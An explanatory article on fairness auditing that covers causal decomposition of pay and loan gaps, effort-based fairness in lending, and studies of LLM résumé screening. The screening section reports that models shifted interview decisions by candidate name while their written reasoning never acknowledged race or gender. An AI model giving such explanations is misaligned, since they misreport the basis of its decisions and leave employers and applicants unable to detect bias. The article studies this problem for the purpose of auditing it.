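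In the loan model, the direct effect is zero because the lender doesn't use group membership. If group membership affects the postcode, the indirect effect is 15 points and the spurious effect is zero. If the two only share a common cause, the indirect effect is zero and the spurious effect is 15 points. The Shapley decomposition attributes 15 points to the postcode in both cases.

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the method to US government employees in 2018 census data, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect of $5,126 through marital status, education and work-related features. Age, race and nationality accounted for a spurious effect of $1,675. The paper's signs are inconsistent, but the three figures add up to roughly $14,000 only if the spurious effect narrowed the gap.

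The direct effect covers everything that doesn't go through a measured mediator, so they are too quick to treat it as evidence that employers paid women less for being women. If women had more often taken years out of work and the data didn't record this, the effect of those years would count as direct. In the loan model, an analyst who had no data on postcodes would attribute the whole gap to direct discrimination, even though the lender doesn't know anyone's group.

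### Which paths are unfair

Splitting a disparity into its causal parts can't determine which parts are acceptable. In the 1970s, men were 14% more likely than women to get into the University of California, Berkeley, partly because men and women applied to different departments. Most people would object if the university had used an applicant's sex directly, but Plečko and Bareinboim note that people might accept a difference that arises from applicants' choice of department. Others might ask why women were applying to departments that rejected more people.

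US law makes a similar distinction. A practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group can be unlawful unless the organisation can defend it as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim's procedure therefore asks the user to list the variables that count as necessary, and tests only the remaining paths for this kind of discrimination. In the census example, the analyst decides that differences due to age, race and nationality are not discriminatory. An analyst who decided that they were could reach a different verdict from the same data.

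Even a gap of zero can require such a judgement. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants using a test on which older candidates do better, and on which women do better than men of the same age. The female candidates are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. The two effects are 14 percentage points each and cancel exactly. The data are the same whether women leave because they prefer other careers or because firms treat them badly. The outcome may be acceptable in the first case, but in the second the company is benefiting from the bad treatment, since it gets better accountants without hiring more women.

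Counterfactual fairness needs a judgement even earlier. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. To compare the refused member of group B with an imagined counterpart in group A, someone must decide whether the counterpart had the same parents, grew up in the same street and went to the same school.

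The lender might defend its postcode rule by arguing that people in that area repay more often. A regulator might reply that the difference in repayment results from past discrimination. Even if they agreed on every number in this section, they could disagree about whether the gap in outcomes is unfair.

### Equal approval, unequal effort

Two groups with the same approval rate may have very different prospects after a refusal. In the version of the loan model in which 75% of group B has savings, the lender approves 45% of each group. If refused applicants can save but can't move house or erase missed payments, those with neither a clean history nor the postcode have no recourse. They make up 18% of refused applicants in group A and 73% in group B.

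*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures inequality in the effort that two groups need to get approved. A refused applicant's effort is the smallest weighted change that would lead to approval, and the effort gap is the difference between the two groups' average effort. A second version of the measure also accounts for the consequences of each action, as causal recourse does.

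One study used records of 9,195 US mortgages from 2018. Women and men repaid at almost the same rate (93.1% and 93.2%) and had similar credit scores, but the women had lower incomes and smaller loans. Even when a model was trained to approve women and men at almost equal rates, the women it refused were further from approval than the men it refused.

The difference in effort was modest and varied a lot between runs. It averaged 0.125 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.093, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Lenders had granted all the mortgages in the data, so the "refused" applicants are borrowers whom the model would have refused. The gap might be larger or absent among people whom real lenders turn away.

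Fang and colleagues reduced the gap by adding a penalty for it to the training objective. The simple version of the penalty cut the gap by more than half with little loss of accuracy. The causal version cut it by more than 90%, but made predictions worse and raised expected losses on loans.

A smaller effort gap doesn't always mean that a loan is easier for anyone to get. Average effort in a group also falls when the model refuses more people who are just short of the cut-off, since they need to change very little. Fang and colleagues suggest that the simple version tightened the standard for marginal applicants, so a lender should also check how each group's approval rate changed. They accept that an effort gap alone doesn't prove unfairness, because one group's refused applicants may be less likely to repay.

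### Language models that screen job applicants

The lender's rule has only three inputs, so an auditor can find the proxy by inspecting it. A language model given a whole résumé has thousands of possible proxies, such as a name or a hobby. It can also write out reasons for its decision, but these may not make it easier to audit.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested this by asking models whether to interview a candidate. The study used real résumés from information technology and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. This queries the model directly, so any consistent difference in interview rates must come from the name. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

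These instructions kept the differences close to zero when the prompts were short and simple. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the tests, differences in interview rates reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

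Removing the phrases that emphasise diversity from Meta's page made little difference, so they probably don't explain the direction of the gap. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender as a reason. They also looked closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge the candidate's race or gender in any of them. An employer who read only these explanations would have found sensible remarks about skills and experience, and no sign of the bias.

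The team had more success inside the models. For each layer, they took the average activity for text about one group, subtracted the average for the other, and rescaled the result to get a direction u for race or gender. They then changed the model's activity a at every word:

$$a'=a-(a\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

The change sets every candidate's position along u to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Setting it to zero instead badly damaged some of the models.

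This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers could try it only on open models. An employer that rents a commercial model would have to rely on the model's developer to apply it.

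The same directions also worked when the résumés only hinted at race. In one test, the résumés had no names but listed an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black universities, and the change removed most of that gap too. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the college and using it, because the directions came from separate, artificial text about race and gender rather than about other things a college can suggest, such as prestige.

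Some of the sensitivity to names may be part of a more general problem. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models which rank applicants can react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. That would explain erratic decisions, but these should harm both groups about equally, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps that consistently went in one direction. The models they tested are more than a year old, so newer ones may have larger or smaller gaps. An employer would need to repeat the test with its own prompts, since adding a few sentences changed the result.

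### Attribution as a first screen

Researchers often recommend using explanations to detect unfairness. In 2024, Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 papers that made such claims and concluded that the claims were often vague, lacked a clear ethical basis or didn't match what the methods could do. They recommend treating explanations as one tool among many.

Attribution can still be useful early in an audit. Comparing the groups' average SHAP scores requires only the model, some data and people's group membership, not an agreed causal graph. In the loan model, this comparison immediately identifies the postcode, which the scores for a single applicant don't. The differences in average scores also sum to the gap in average predictions, so a developer can't make the total disappear by moving the model's reliance from one feature to another. In the census model, the total did not disappear when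 the reliance moved from sex to marital status.

Finding no difference between groups is less informative. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that equal average scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. Parity can hold without them because differences can cancel, as they do when group B has more savings. Outcomes can also be unequal when the averages match, because averages leave out how the predictions are spread. For example, a model might give everyone in one group a 50% chance of repaying, and give half of the other group 30% and half 70%. The averages are equal, but a lender with a cut-off of 60% would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. Researchers have also shown that attributions can conceal a model's reliance on a protected trait.

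An auditor who finds a suspicious feature should therefore change the model and measure the gap again. For the postcode, the auditor would run the rule without it on the same applicants and compare the approval rates. This takes no more data than the screen did.
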